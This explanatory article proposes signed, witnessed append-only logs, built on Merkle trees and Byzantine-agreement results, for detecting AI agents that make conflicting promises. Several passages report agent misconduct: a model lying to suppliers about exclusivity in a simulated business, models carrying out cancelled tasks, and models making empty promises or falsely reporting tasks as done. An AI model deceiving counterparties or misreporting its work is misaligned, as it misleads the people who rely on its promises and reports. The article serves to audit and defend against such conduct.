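# Shared append-only logs for detecting conflicting commitments by AI agents

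## What problem would a shared log of AI agents' promises solve?

A shared append-only log of commitments is a proposed public record meant to reveal when an AI agent has made promises to different parties and cannot keep them all. AI agents are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks such as buying goods or renting out computers. Each agent would sign its promises and publish them in the log. Anyone could read the log and agents could add to it, but nobody could remove or change an old entry without detection.

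Suppose an agent controls 100 machine-hours of computing for Friday and promises 70 of them to buyer B and 60 to buyer C. It could keep either promise but not both, because together they total 130 hours. Either buyer could inspect the machines and read its own agreement without finding the conflict, because only the agent knows about both promises.

An agent can make conflicting commitments without any bad intent. *The eager bidder problem* (Schillo, Fischer and Kray, 2001) describes how this happens in the contract net, a protocol in which software agents bid for tasks. An agent that bids in many auctions at once has to decide when to set resources aside. If it does so early and loses the auction, it has tied up resources that other tasks could have used, but if it waits, it may commit to more work than it can do. Agents can also make conflicting commitments on purpose. The business magazine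 Inc. reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 lied to suppliers about exclusivity while running a simulated business for the testing company Andon Labs. No supplier can check a promise of exclusivity from its own dealings.

Parts of such a log already appear in proposals for agents that work across organisations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists a shared tamper-evident log among its foundational controls, along with signed records of what each participant's agents did. *From Cloud-Native to Trust-Native* (2025) proposes that each agent sign a document stating its operating limits, and that a fingerprint of the document be stored on a shared ledger. These records cover actions and general policies, whereas a log of commitments would hold promises to particular parties, which its readers would compare to find conflicts.

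### Commitments, conflicts and equivocation

A commitment is a signed promise by one party, the debtor, to another, the creditor, to do something, possibly only if a condition holds. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) writes a commitment's content as six items, ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩, drawing on older work on multi-agent systems. Debtor x owes creditor y the action α once the condition φ holds, within the time window δ, unless ρ releases the debtor. In B's case, x is the agent, y is B, α is supplying 70 machine-hours and δ is Friday. The condition φ might be that B pays by Thursday, or there might be no condition.

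A commitment is live from when the debtor makes it until the debtor keeps it, an authorised party releases it, or it expires. According to Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, the creditor can release it, and so can anyone whom the creditor or the operator's policy authorises, whatever their rank. If B releases the agent from its promise on Wednesday, the 60 hours for C no longer conflict with anything. A log therefore has to record releases as well as promises.

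AI agents can lose track of which of their promises still stand. Wei and colleagues put six language models into a scripted company chat in which the model promised a colleague it would do a task and someone later cancelled it. The smallest Qwen model they tested carried out the task in 69% of the runs where that colleague cancelled it directly, often after acknowledging the cancellation a few turns earlier. When five of the models kept a written ledger of their commitments, four stopped carrying out cancelled tasks.

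A set of live commitments by one debtor is a conflict if the debtor cannot keep them all. *Local and Global Trust Based on the Concept of Promises* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2009) formally defines two promises from one agent, possibly to different recipients, as incompatible when they "cannot be realized physically at the same time". The paper reserves the word "conflict" for incompatible promises to the same recipient, but the wider sense is the useful one here. It also defines the scope of a promise as the set of agents who know of it. If an agent makes one promise to B and another to C, their scopes are {agent, B} and {agent, C}. Publishing both promises in a log extends each scope to every reader of the log.

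The definition refers to a "set" of promises because promises can conflict as a group even when every pair is compatible. Suppose the agent promises 40 hours each to B, C and a third buyer, D. Any two of these promises total 80 hours and fit, but all three total 120 and do not. Comparing the promises two at a time would miss the conflict, so a conflict check has to add up all live promises for the same Friday.

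Equivocation is narrower than conflict. It means signing two statements when a fixed rule forbids one party from signing both. Suppose each agent must number its entries and may never sign two different entries under one number. An agent that signs different promises to B and C, both as entry 12, has equivocated, and the two signed texts are enough to show it. If it had numbered them 12 and 13, it would not have equivocated under this rule, but its promises of 70 and 60 hours would still conflict. Establishing that conflict also requires knowing that the agent has only 100 hours and that neither buyer has released it from its promise.

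### Hashes and signatures

Log entries can serve as evidence only if readers can tell who wrote them and whether anyone has altered them since. Two cryptographic techniques let readers check this.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a different one. With a good function, nobody can in practice find two texts with the same hash, so a hash can identify a text much as a fingerprint identifies a person.

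A digital signature is a mark that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, sets out the procedure. The agent has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may know. It writes out its promise to B, computes the hash of the text, and combines the hash with its private key to produce the signature. B computes the hash of the text it receives and checks the signature against it with the agent's public key. The check fails if anyone has changed the text or signed it with a different key.

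B can pass the same text and signature to a stranger, who can repeat the check. Suppose an auditor working for C wants to know whether the agent has sold Friday's hours elsewhere. If B merely reported a promise of 70 hours, the auditor would have to wonder whether B, perhaps a rival for the same machines, had made it up. The signature lets the auditor check the promise without trusting B, and the agent cannot plausibly deny the promise later. NIST calls this property non-repudiation. It depends on the private key staying secret, because a thief with the key could sign promises in the agent's name. The signature also ties the promise only to a key. Linking that key to a person or company that will answer for the agent is a separate task, which *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls identity binding.

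A signed promise proves that the agent made it, but doesn't show what else the agent has signed. C's auditor can't ask B for anything without knowing that B exists, and B has no particular reason to volunteer information.

### How a public ledger exposes a coin spent twice

Digital money has the same problem, because a digital coin is data that its owner can sign over to one person and then to another. *A Survey on Security and Privacy Issues of Bitcoin* (Conti, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) describes Alice using the same coins in two simultaneous transactions, one paying Bob and one paying Carol. Both signatures are genuine. If Bob and Carol each check only their own copy of the records, both may accept the payment, which is called double-spending.

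Nakamoto explained in *Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper that proposed the currency, that a coin can be spent twice because a payee can check the chain of signatures through which it reached the payer, but not whether an earlier owner had already signed it away to someone else. To confirm that a transaction did not happen, one has to "be aware of all transactions". A central mint can do that, since every payment passes through it and it decides which came first. Nakamoto wanted to avoid depending on a mint, so Bitcoin's users announce all transactions publicly, and a network of computers agrees on the order in which they arrived.

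The check is then simple. Each transaction identifies the coins it spends by the hash of the earlier transaction that created them and by their position in that transaction's list of outputs. Each output is either spent or unspent, and the network's computers accept a new block only if none of its transactions spends an output that is already spent. If two transfers compete for the same coins, only the earlier one counts.

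Agreement on the order takes time to become secure, because an attacker with enough computing power could build a rival history without the payment. Nakamoto calculates that an attacker with a tenth of the network's computing power has less than one chance in a thousand of succeeding once five further blocks have followed the payment. The payee has to wait for 24 blocks to get the same assurance if the attacker has three tenths. A buyer of machine-hours who relied on a fresh log entry would also have to consider how likely that entry was to change later.

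The parts of a coin ledger correspond to parts of a log of promises as follows.

| Ledger of coins | Log of promises |
|---|---|
| A coin, with its identifier | A capacity, such as the agent's 100 machine-hours on Friday |
| A transfer of the coin | A commitment of some of that capacity |
| The public ledger | The append-only log |
| A second transfer of the same coin | Live commitments that exceed the capacity |
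| The network rejects the second transfer | A monitor, meaning a party that reads the log and looks for conflicts, reports the excess |

Bitcoin's way of giving change could also stop an agent from promising more hours than it has. A Bitcoin transaction always spends an entire output. In Conti and colleagues' example, Bob holds an output of 50 coins and wants to pay Alice 5, so his transaction creates an output of 5 for her and returns 45 to him. If a data centre issued Friday's 100 hours as a single token on such a ledger, the agent's promise to B would split the token into 70 for B and 30 for the agent. A later transfer of 60 to C would fail at once because the agent would have only 30 left.

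### Where promises differ from coins

A coin exists only in the ledger, in a standard form, so any reader can check mechanically whether it has been spent twice. Few promises are backed by a token like this. The agent's 100 hours are physical capacity that exists outside the log. A monitor can add promises of 70 and 60 hours to get 130, but that total is a conflict only if the capacity is below 130, and the log contains the true capacity only if someone trustworthy has entered it. Chan and colleagues point to the same obstacle for smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that execute an agreement automatically. These programs work well for moving money on the blockchain, but they are no use where the terms depend on facts in the physical world that the program can't reliably access.

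Conflicts are also harder to detect because promises can be conditional, vague or renegotiated. If the agent promises C 60 hours only if B cancels, the two entries still add up to 130, but there is no conflict. If it promises C "priority on Friday", a monitor has no number to add. And if B agrees on Wednesday to take 40 hours instead of 70, the total falls to exactly 100 and a real conflict disappears. Coin payments don't have these problems. A payee who changes his mind can send the money back in a new transaction, but he cannot cancel the first one.

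Detecting conflicting promises also requires knowing which ones come from the same agent. Bitcoin's double-spending check works without this kind of link, because it tracks coins rather than their owners. Nakamoto even recommended a new pair of keys for every transaction, so that outsiders could not link payments to one owner. If the agent signed its promise to B with one key and its promise to C with another, a monitor would see two debtors with one modest promise each and miss the conflict.

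The difference from Bitcoin that seems hardest to repair is that a promise can be valid without being logged. A Bitcoin payment takes effect only if it enters the ledger, so the payee has every reason to insist on the entry. But an agent could log its 70 hours for B and agree to the 60 for C in a private message, and every entry in the log would still be authentic. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) distinguishes a log's integrity, meaning that nobody has tampered with its entries, from its completeness, meaning that everything that should be there is there. Hashes and signatures protect integrity. To check completeness, an auditor needs another record that the agent does not write and that every relevant action has to pass through. A mail gateway can keep such a record of the emails an agent sends, but a promise may not pass through any system that could record it.

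### Four failures that are easy to confuse

An agent's creditor can be let down in several ways, and a log that exposes conflicts helps directly with only one of them.

The promises of 70 and 60 conflict because the agent could keep either one but not both, and the evidence exists as soon as it has signed both. If both are in the log and readers know the capacity, C can discover on Tuesday that Friday is oversold and buy hours elsewhere. The log would not settle which buyer should get the machines, because the promise to B does not cancel the promise to C merely by being older, whereas Bitcoin has a rule that the earlier transfer counts.

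An agent can break a promise without making a conflicting one. Suppose the agent commits 70 hours to B and nothing to anyone else, then uses all the machines for its own work on Friday. The log contains only one entry, so there is no conflict to detect. B can use that entry in a dispute as dated proof of what the agent owed, but has to establish the breach from what happened on Friday.

Some promises are impossible from the start. If the agent promises B 150 hours when it has only 100, or has no access to the machines at all, it cannot keep that promise, whatever it told C. Tang and colleagues call a promise an empty commitment when the agent has no tools or running environment that could carry it out, as when a chatbot that runs only when the user writes to it says that it will send a reminder tomorrow. They tested models on 293 such requests. Four small open-weight models with no tools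 and no information about their own set-up made an empty promise or falsely reported the task as done in 45.9% of responses, and a frontier model did so in 4.4%. The operator can detect these failures by comparing the promise with the agent's configuration before anyone relies on the promise, but an outside reader of the log usually cannot make that comparison.

The remaining failure is in the log itself and could occur even if the agent had published everything. Whoever operates the log might show B a version that contains only the 70 hours and C a version that contains only the 60, which is called a split view. Each buyer would find the signatures valid, because every entry shown is genuine, and would add up the live commitments to a total below 100. Neither would detect the conflict, though each would believe it had checked for one. To guard against tampering in general, Zhao and colleagues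 ask that a party other than the operator hold a checkpoint, a fixed reference to the state of the log against which others can test later copies. To detect a split view, B and C would have to find out whether they had been given the same checkpoint.

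## How does an append-only log show everyone the same record?

B and C need checkpoints that are short enough to compare easily but still depend on every entry in the log. A Merkle tree produces such a checkpoint by combining the hashes of the entries into a single hash. The best-known use of Merkle trees is Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs for website certificates. A certificate links a website's name to its public key, and the logs let the site's owner find certificates that someone else obtained for that name.

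### A tree over eight commitments

Suppose the log holds six commitments by various agents at 10:00 on Tuesday, and the agent's promises to B and C then become entries 7 and 8. The operator hashes each entry to get h1 to h8. It joins h1 to h2 and hashes the result to get h12, then does the same for the other pairs. It keeps pairing and hashing the results until a single hash, the root, remains.

```
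                    root
              /              \
         h1234                h5678
        /     \              /     \
     h12       h34        h56       h78
     / \       / \        / \       / \
   h1   h2   h3   h4    h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Changing one character of entry 7 would change h7 and every hash above it, including the root. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries and the time. The result, called a signed tree head, serves as the checkpoint.

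B can now check that its promise is in the log without downloading the other seven entries. It needs an inclusion proof, which for entry 7 is the three hashes h8, h56 and h1234. B hashes its own copy of the promise to get h7 and combines that with h8 to get h78. Combining h78 with h56 gives h5678, and combining that with h1234 gives a root, which B compares with the signed root. If they match, the promise is in the log. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, with a proof of three hashes for the last entry in a tree of eight.

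Proofs stay short because doubling the log adds only one hash to a proof. A log passes a billion entries after thirty doublings, so a proof at that size has about 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) built a log of AI agents' actions on one person's computer and reports proofs of 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, at 10,000 entries.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log extends an older one. Suppose B kept the tree head from 10:00, when the log had six entries and its root was the hash of h1234 and h56. The operator now presents a tree head for eight entries and sends h1234, h56 and h78. B combines the first two to rebuild the old root, then combines all three to rebuild the new one. If both match, the first six entries are unchanged and in the same order. If the operator had altered entry 2, it could not find hashes that reproduced both roots.

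### Two valid versions of one log

These proofs do not prevent a split view. An operator that colludes with the agent, or a thief who has stolen the operator's signing key, can build two trees with the same first six entries. Entry 7 is the promise of 70 hours in the tree shown to B and the promise of 60 in the tree shown to C. Each buyer receives a valid inclusion proof, and both trees are consistent with the tree head from 10:00.

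The operator has now signed two different roots for a log of seven entries, and anyone who holds both tree heads can prove it. *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026), a draft protocol for AI agents, says a monitor must treat such a pair as evidence of misbehaviour. The operator cannot merge the two versions later, because a longer log can begin with only one of them. To avoid detection, it has to keep B and C from comparing tree heads for as long as both use the log.

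Readers can expose the split through gossip, meaning they pass on the tree heads they receive. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for chat histories in which a user's devices exchange signed summaries of the account over encrypted channels, so they can tell if the provider has given them different histories. Unlike those devices, B and C don't know about each other, so they would need a public place to post their tree heads. Gossip can also fail if an attacker controls a reader's internet connection. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) points out that such an attacker can block every honest log server, and that a victim who rarely connects from elsewhere may never discover the deception.

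### Witnesses

Syta and colleagues proposed making the comparison before anyone relies on a tree head. The operator sends each new tree head to a group of independent witnesses, collects their signatures and attaches them. Readers reject a tree head that has too few, for instance signatures from less than half the group. They can check this without contacting anyone, so blocking their connection no longer helps an attacker. An attacker with the operator's key would also have to control enough witnesses or show the false tree head to honest ones. (Trusted hardware counters offer another way to stop a server from signing two versions.)

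The CoSi protocol arranges witnesses in a communication tree and combines their signatures on the way up. The reader receives a single signature, typically under 100 bytes, and a note of any missing witnesses. In tests, collecting signatures one by one became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. With CoSi, about 8,000 witnesses could sign in roughly two seconds on a network with simulated round-trip delays of 200 milliseconds, and the largest test had 33,000 witnesses. Adding CoSi to a Certificate Transparency server required changing 315 lines of code.

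Current practice is on a much smaller scale. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes a server that looks up people's encryption keys by email address and publishes its records in a log. Its software accepts a tree head if two of three witnesses have signed it. Google's TrustFabric team, the VPN company Mullvad and Valsorda's company, Geomys, run the witnesses. A witness stores only the latest tree head it has seen from each log. When a new one arrives, the witness checks the consistency proof and signs the tree head, which adds less than a second in total. Witnesses find logs to sign for through the Witness Network's public lists.

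Geomys says in *The Navigli Staging Witness* that its witness updates these lists every 15 minutes. In *Certificate Transparency*, IPng Networks describes a test witness that updates them every three minutes. Both are trial services, and Geomys warns that its own has decent odds of running into bugs. Running a witness evidently takes few resources, but these trials are weaker evidence that enough independent organisations would do it reliably for a log on which large sums depended.

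There must be enough witnesses that any two tree heads readers accept share an honest one, because an honest witness would not sign two incompatible versions. Under a two-of-three rule, any two accepted tree heads share at least one witness. But if the second witness is dishonest, the operator can get B's version signed by the first and second witnesses and C's by the second and third. Syta and colleagues cite the rule that a group needs 3f + 1 members to tolerate f dishonest ones, so tolerating one takes at least four witnesses and tolerating 1,000 takes at least 3,001.

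If readers require only three signatures out of ten, two versions might have no witness in common. Valsorda notes that monitors would then have to see signatures from at least eight witnesses, because any eight must include at least one of the reader's three. Witnesses can also help by publishing what they sign. *The Agent Record* (2026), a draft design for logs of AI agents' histories, requires them to publish it somewhere the log's operator cannot write. The draft also discounts a witness's first signature on a log, because the witness has no earlier tree head to compare with.

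### Finding every promise by one agent

A log with many witnesses can still contain the promises of both 70 and 60 hours, because witnesses check how the log grows and don't have to read its entries. Someone must also find the agent's promises and add them up. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* distinguishes checking the operator from searching for entries that reveal wrongdoing, and warns that people often do only some of the checks and believe they have verified the log.

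C's inclusion proof covers only the promise to C. Valsorda's key server has the same limitation. A proof shows that a key is in the log but not that it is the latest key for that email address, and a monitor has to download the whole log to find out. C can easily read eight entries, but not a billion for one purchase. It could ask a search service for all of the agent's entries, but a dishonest service could leave out the promise to B and still return valid inclusion proofs for the other entries.

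*The Agent Record* gives each agent a separate log. If the agent's tree head gives a size of 12, C fetches 12 entries and recomputes the root, which will not match the one in the tree head if the server has withheld or replaced any of them. C must also check that the tree head is recent. Otherwise the operator could answer on Tuesday with a genuine tree head from Monday, when the agent had not yet promised anything for Friday. Valsorda's first version had this gap, and he suggests closing it by checking the times on the witnesses' signatures.

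An authenticated dictionary lets C look up one agent in a tree that all agents share. An item's name determines its place in this tree, whereas the log's tree stores entries in order of arrival. Suppose the dictionary has eight places, numbered 000 to 111 in binary, and hashing the words "agent, Friday" gives 101. C starts at the root and goes right, left, then right. Any record of the agent's Friday promises has to be in that place, and three hashes connect the place's contents to the signed root, as in an inclusion proof.

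An empty place holds a fixed value that means "empty", and the same three hashes prove that no record exists. A real dictionary might have 2^256 possible places, so that two names would practically never share one, and use shortcuts for the long empty branches. For commitments, each place could hold the number of the agent's promises for that day and a root calculated from them. C would fetch that many promises and check them against the root, as with a separate log.

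Messaging services use similar designs, called key transparency, to let people look up each other's encryption keys. According to Valsorda, Apple, WhatsApp and Signal have deployed it. Key transparency is considerably more complex than a plain log, but it offers better privacy and handles large numbers of users better in some settings. Valsorda and his colleagues are working on verifiable indexes, which would add lookups to an ordinary log, and expect them to be ready for production before the end of 2026.

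A proof of absence applies to only one version of the dictionary. An operator could include B's promise at 10:05 and drop it at 10:10, so someone has to check every update. In key transparency, users' own software usually checks their entries while outside auditors check the structure, according to *Updates in Witness Ecosystem*, a 2024 presentation to the IETF. B could likewise keep checking that its 70 hours are still on record.

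### Five minutes on Tuesday

Even an honest operator needs time to publish. The system behind *The Agent Record* signs a new tree head every five minutes. With that interval and a dictionary for lookups, the agent's two sales might go as follows.

- **10:00.** The operator publishes a tree head for six entries. The agent has no commitments for Friday.
- **10:01.** The agent signs its promise of 70 hours to B and submits it. B looks up the agent in the 10:00 version, gets a valid proof that it has promised nothing for Friday, and pays.
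- **10:03.** The agent signs its promise of 60 hours to C and submits that too. The 10:00 version is still the latest, so C gets the same valid proof and pays.
- **10:05.** The operator publishes a tree head for eight entries, including both promises.
- **10:06.** A monitor adds 70 and 60, compares the total with the agent's capacity of 100, and reports the excess.

Both buyers checked the log correctly, and both paid for hours that the agent could not supply in full. Witnesses in this system also work on a five-minute cycle, so if the buyers had waited for them too, they might not have had a witnessed record of the promises until 10:10.

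A signed receipt would not let C learn at 10:03 about the promise to B. *The Agent Record* recommends that the operator return one when it accepts an entry, so that an agent or buyer can prove the omission if the entry never appears. Certificate Transparency logs likewise return a signed timestamp for a submission, which is a promise to add the certificate.

A few minutes' delay may do little harm here if C can get its money back, since it has until Friday to buy hours elsewhere. But if the job starts at once or the payment is final, the monitor's report comes too late. Syta and colleagues raise the same objection to checking certificates after use, because victims must then race the attacker. Publishing more often shortens the delay. Valsorda's server can publish every second, but an agent could still make two promises within the same second.

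C can avoid the problem by treating the promise as made only after it has checked the log. It receives the signed promise at 10:03 but does not pay. At 10:05 it learns that its promise is entry 8 and adds up all the agent's Friday commitments up to that point. It finds 70 hours in entry 7, gets a total of 130, and declines. B follows the same rule but counts only up to entry 7, gets 70, and goes ahead. Because each buyer counts only as far as its own entry, they do not both withdraw. C then has to log a release, or the next buyer would count 60 hours that nobody expects to receive. This rule makes every purchase wait for the next tree head.

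The operator could also make the check and reject the promise to C before it enters the log, much as Bitcoin's network rejects a second payment with the same coin. The architecture that Birkholz and colleagues describe lets an operator set its own conditions for accepting entries, but the operator has to publish them in the log and give auditors enough information to repeat each check. The operator would still need to know the agent's capacity, and it would gain the power to decide which promises other people could make on the log.

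### What current proposals for agents record

Most current designs record who an agent is or what it has done. The SCITT architecture by Birkholz and colleagues is more general and covers signed statements about products, beginning with software. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) issued it as a proposed standard in June 2026. Its mandatory checks cover the issuer's signature and identity but don't compare a new statement with earlier ones. It explicitly permits different issuers to make conflicting statements about the same product and leaves readers to decide whom to trust. In SCITT, "equivocation" refers only to a log service giving readers inconsistent proofs.

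*The Agent Record* and Hood's protocol have no such standing. They are Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire after six months and that their authors may replace at any time. Neither defines a test for conflict between commitments. *The Agent Record* covers an agent's keys, its history, and hashes of its stored memory. It also lets agents sign claims about one another and dispute them, but it has no entry type for promises and no fields for an amount, a deadline or a release.

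A registry with more than 600 AI agents uses the design behind *The Agent Record*, but as of the August 2026 draft, no outside developer had rebuilt its verification software from the text. The project's own audit had found that an error in how the software halved large numbers meant someone could forge inclusion and consistency proofs for logs of more than 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) entries. B and C would be relying on this software as well as on the mathematics of Merkle trees, which was sound.

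Hood's log requires support for five events in an agent's life: creation, suspension, reinstatement, deprecation and revocation. Only the platform that issued the agent's identity may submit entries. This prevents agents from forging their own records, but it also means an agent could not log a promise itself. The operator makes six checks before accepting an entry, such as whether the signature is valid and the event type is registered, but it does not check whether the entry contradicts an older one. Hood leaves agents' statements about their next actions to other protocols and defers the rules for witnesses to a later version.

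Other work records more of what agents do. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), also an Internet-Draft, proposes a format for an agent's messages, tool calls and reasoning. A promise to B could appear there as text in a message, but a monitor would first have to recognise it as a promise. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) seals the record of a whole agent run with a signature, a timestamp and a Merkle log. It detected all three kinds of tampering tested. However, whoever holds the signing key can still sign a false record, and no later check would detect it.

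Zhang's system gives agents a budget of "energy", a measure of how much they may do on the user's computer, and requires that the energy already spent plus the energy reserved for pending actions stay within the budget. B and C need a similar calculation, which adds up the agent's live commitments and compares the total with 100 machine-hours. Zhang's system can enforce its limit because a single trusted program handles every action on that computer, whereas the agent can make its deals with B and C without any one program handling both.

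## What does it take to stop a party telling different things to different listeners?

Witnesses make it hard for a log's operator to sign two versions of the log, but the agent could still sign two versions of its own entry 12 and send one to B and the other to C. Computer scientists have studied this kind of lie since about 1980, because it also breaks systems in which several computers keep copies of the same data. They call a fault Byzantine if the faulty computer may do anything, including sending false messages. In a crash fault, which is milder, the computer just stops.

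### Three parties and one liar

Suppose the agent and the two buyers, B and C, have to agree on the contents of entry 12. Any one of the three may be faulty, and their messages are unsigned. The agent tells each buyer what the entry contains, and the buyers then tell each other what they heard. B heard "70 hours for B", but C reports hearing "60 hours for C".

B can explain this in two ways. The agent may have told B and C different things, or it may have told both of them "70 hours for B" and C is lying. If C is lying, B should keep the honest agent's version. But B can't tell the two cases apart, so it has to keep 70 in both. C reasons the same way and keeps 60. If the agent lied, two honest buyers now hold different versions of entry 12.

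Agreement in this setting requires n > 3f, where n is the number of parties and f is the maximum number that may be faulty. The same rule applies to witnesses. *On the Price of Equivocation in Byzantine Agreement* (Jaffe, Moscibroda and Sen, 2012) traces this bound to equivocation, which it describes as an act involving three parties: a liar and two honest listeners who hear different things. If every message went over a channel that all parties hear, n > 2f would be enough, so three parties could tolerate one liar.

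### Repeating what one has heard

Reliable broadcast uses extra messages to achieve something close to a common channel. The best-known version, Bracha's, dates from the 1980s. Suppose a third buyer, D, joins, so that there are four parties and one may be faulty. The agent sends entry 12 to everyone, and each recipient echoes the first version it receives to all the others. A party sends everyone a "ready" message for a version once it has either three matching echoes or two ready messages from others for that version. It accepts the entry once it has three ready messages for the same version.

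Suppose the agent sends the 70-hour version to B and the 60-hour version to C and D, and echoes both versions itself. The 70-hour version gets two echoes and the 60-hour version three, so only the 60-hour version can go forward. Both versions couldn't go forward under any other split either, because any two groups of three among the four parties share an honest member, who echoes only one version.

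If B has received three ready messages, at least two came from honest parties, who sent them to everyone. Those two are enough to make C and D send ready messages too, so every honest party eventually accepts the same version.

The recipients only have to count echoes and don't need special hardware, but they have to trust that fewer than a third of the parties are faulty. A faulty agent can also leave them waiting forever by sending out different versions so that none gets three echoes.

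### A counter that never repeats a number

Trusted hardware can reduce the number of parties needed. *Attested Append-Only Memory* (Chun, Maniatis and colleagues, 2007) proposed giving each computer a small trusted log, called A2M. The computer's owner can append a value to the log but can't change an earlier one. The hardware returns an attestation, which is a signed statement of the value and its position. B accepts a text as entry 12 only if it comes with an attestation for position 12, and the hardware never issues attestations of two different values for the same position.

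TrInc, a later design by Levin and colleagues, keeps only a counter and a key. *Classifying Trusted Hardware via Unidirectional Communication* (Ben-David and Nayak, 2021) describes a simplified version. The agent gives the device a number c and a message m. If c is higher than any number used so far, the device returns an attestation of (prev, c, m), where prev is the last number it attested. Otherwise, it returns nothing. So once the device has attested an agent's promise to B as entry 12, the agent can't get a second entry 12.

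The agent can still have its promise to C attested as entry 13 and hope that C never sees entry 12. But C can tell from the item prev that entry 12 exists, and can refuse to go on until it has seen that entry. *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance using Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes a protocol with this check, in which honest participants never accept a message unless its number directly follows the last. Without the check, the agent could give B the even-numbered entries and C the odd ones and never use a number twice.

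Everyone has to trust the device, which sits in the agent's own computer. It must keep its key secret and preserve its counter when the power fails, because an owner who could restore an old state could reuse number 12. A small device is easier to verify. Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues (2025), in *TNIC*, estimate that users of Intel TDX, a general-purpose trusted environment, must trust at least two million lines of code. They put the counters and keys in a network card instead and formally verified its security protocols. Users still have to trust the card's manufacturer, its supply chain and the supplier of the circuit design.

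### Memory with one writer

Shared memory can do the same job if it enforces write permissions. Each party gets a region of memory that only it can write and everyone can read. The agent writes entry 12 in its region. It could still overwrite the entry after B has read it and before C does, so the buyers have to compare what they read. (Some designs use "sticky" memory, which nobody can change after the first write.)

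In the protocol from *The Impact of RDMA on Agreement* (2019), each reader copies the entry into its own memory region, signs the copy, and only then reads everyone else's region. It continues only if it finds matching signed copies from at least f + 1 parties, where f is the maximum number of faulty parties, and no copy that differs. If B and C read different versions and C writes its copy after B, C will see B's conflicting copy and stop. A further stage of signed proofs ensures that once one honest party accepts an entry, all of them can. The protocol needs only 2f + 1 parties in total, but everyone has to trust the memory to enforce its permissions and to fail only by crashing.

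Ben-David and Nayak prove that this kind of shared memory is strictly stronger than trusted counters if more than one party may be faulty. With counters alone, a slow network can delay the messages between B and C in both directions, so each goes ahead without hearing from the other. With shared memory, at least one of them hears from the other in every round. In a doctoral thesis, Madsen distinguishes a strong form of non-equivocation from a weaker one to describe what the known mechanisms provide.

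Preventing equivocation can be fast. *uBFT* (Aguilera, Murat and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that keeps copies of a service on 2f + 1 computers and uses single-writer memory to prevent equivocation. It answered requests in as little as 10 microseconds. MinBFT, which uses Intel's trusted hardware, took at least 50 times as long, while Mu, which tolerates only crashes, took about half as long as uBFT. uBFT is this fast when every computer responds promptly, because it then uses neither signatures nor the trusted memory. When it has to fall back on them, it is only about twice as fast as MinBFT. Either delay is negligible compared with the five minutes between tree heads in the earlier example. But uBFT runs inside a data centre where all the computers can reach the trusted memory, and buyers at different companies would first have to agree on who should run such a memory.

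### What the 2012 theorem says

The designers of A2M and TrInc got by with 2f + 1 computers instead of 3f + 1, and their papers gave the credit to non-equivocation. In 2012 Clement, Junqueira and colleagues, in *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation*, showed that this was only half of the explanation. They define non-equivocation through a test, valid_p(k, m), which is true only if party p has produced message m under number k. The guarantee is

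valid_p(k, m) and valid_p(k, m′) ⇒ m = m′.

In words, p can't validate two different messages under one number.

The other requirement is transferable authentication, which means that C can repeat B's check on any message B passes on. Digital signatures allow this, but message authentication codes do not, because B checks them with a secret key that only B and the sender share.

The results hold for asynchronous networks, in which messages arrive eventually but may take any length of time.

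| What the parties have | Parties needed to tolerate f Byzantine faults |
|---|---|
| Neither property | 3f + 1 |
| Non-equivocation only | 3f + 1 |
| Transferable signatures only | 3f + 1 |
| Both | 2f + 1 |

The research blog Decentralized Thoughts reduces both impossibility proofs to three parties, which here can be the agent, B and C. Suppose they have signatures but no mechanism for non-equivocation. The agent sends B a signed 70-hour version of entry 12 and C a signed 60-hour version, and the network delays all messages between B and C. B can't wait for C indefinitely, because C may have crashed, so B accepts the 70-hour version. C accepts the 60-hour version for the same reason. When their messages arrive, the two signed versions prove that the agent lied, but B and C have already acted.

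Without signatures, non-equivocation doesn't stop B from lying about what the agent said. This time the agent is honest and sends the same entry 12 to both buyers, but its message to C is slow. B lies to C about what the entry says. B has not equivocated, because it has told only one version to one listener. C has to be willing to act on B's word alone, because the agent might have told B the truth and then crashed. C can't tell that case from this one, so it accepts B's false version. If the agent had signed the entry, B could not have produced a signature for the false text.

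When both properties hold, Clement and colleagues can convert a protocol that tolerates f crashes into one that tolerates f Byzantine faults, with the same number of parties and messages. Every message carries a number, a signature, and a full history of what its sender has received and sent. The recipient runs a copy of the sender's program on the messages the sender received, in order, and checks that it produces exactly the messages the sender sent. It then checks the messages inside the history in the same way. Non-equivocation prevents two recipients from getting different histories. A faulty party can therefore only follow the program or fall silent, and a crash-tolerant protocol already tolerates silence.

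Clement and colleagues call their method "clearly not a practical strategy" because each recipient replays almost the whole system for every message. *The Impact of RDMA on Agreement* applies their construction to shared memory and also has trouble checking messages nested inside other messages.

The theorem also needs qualifying, because replaying a program tests its output only if the same inputs always give the same result. No deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement in an asynchronous network where even one party may crash, so many protocols for such networks make random choices. A recipient who replays one of these can't tell whether a faulty sender drew its random number fairly or picked a convenient one. On this reading, Giantsidi and colleagues' description of the conversion as always possible is too broad. *Revisiting the Power of Non-Equivocation in Distributed Protocols*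 (Ben-David, Chan and Shi, 2022) re-examines how much non-equivocation can do.

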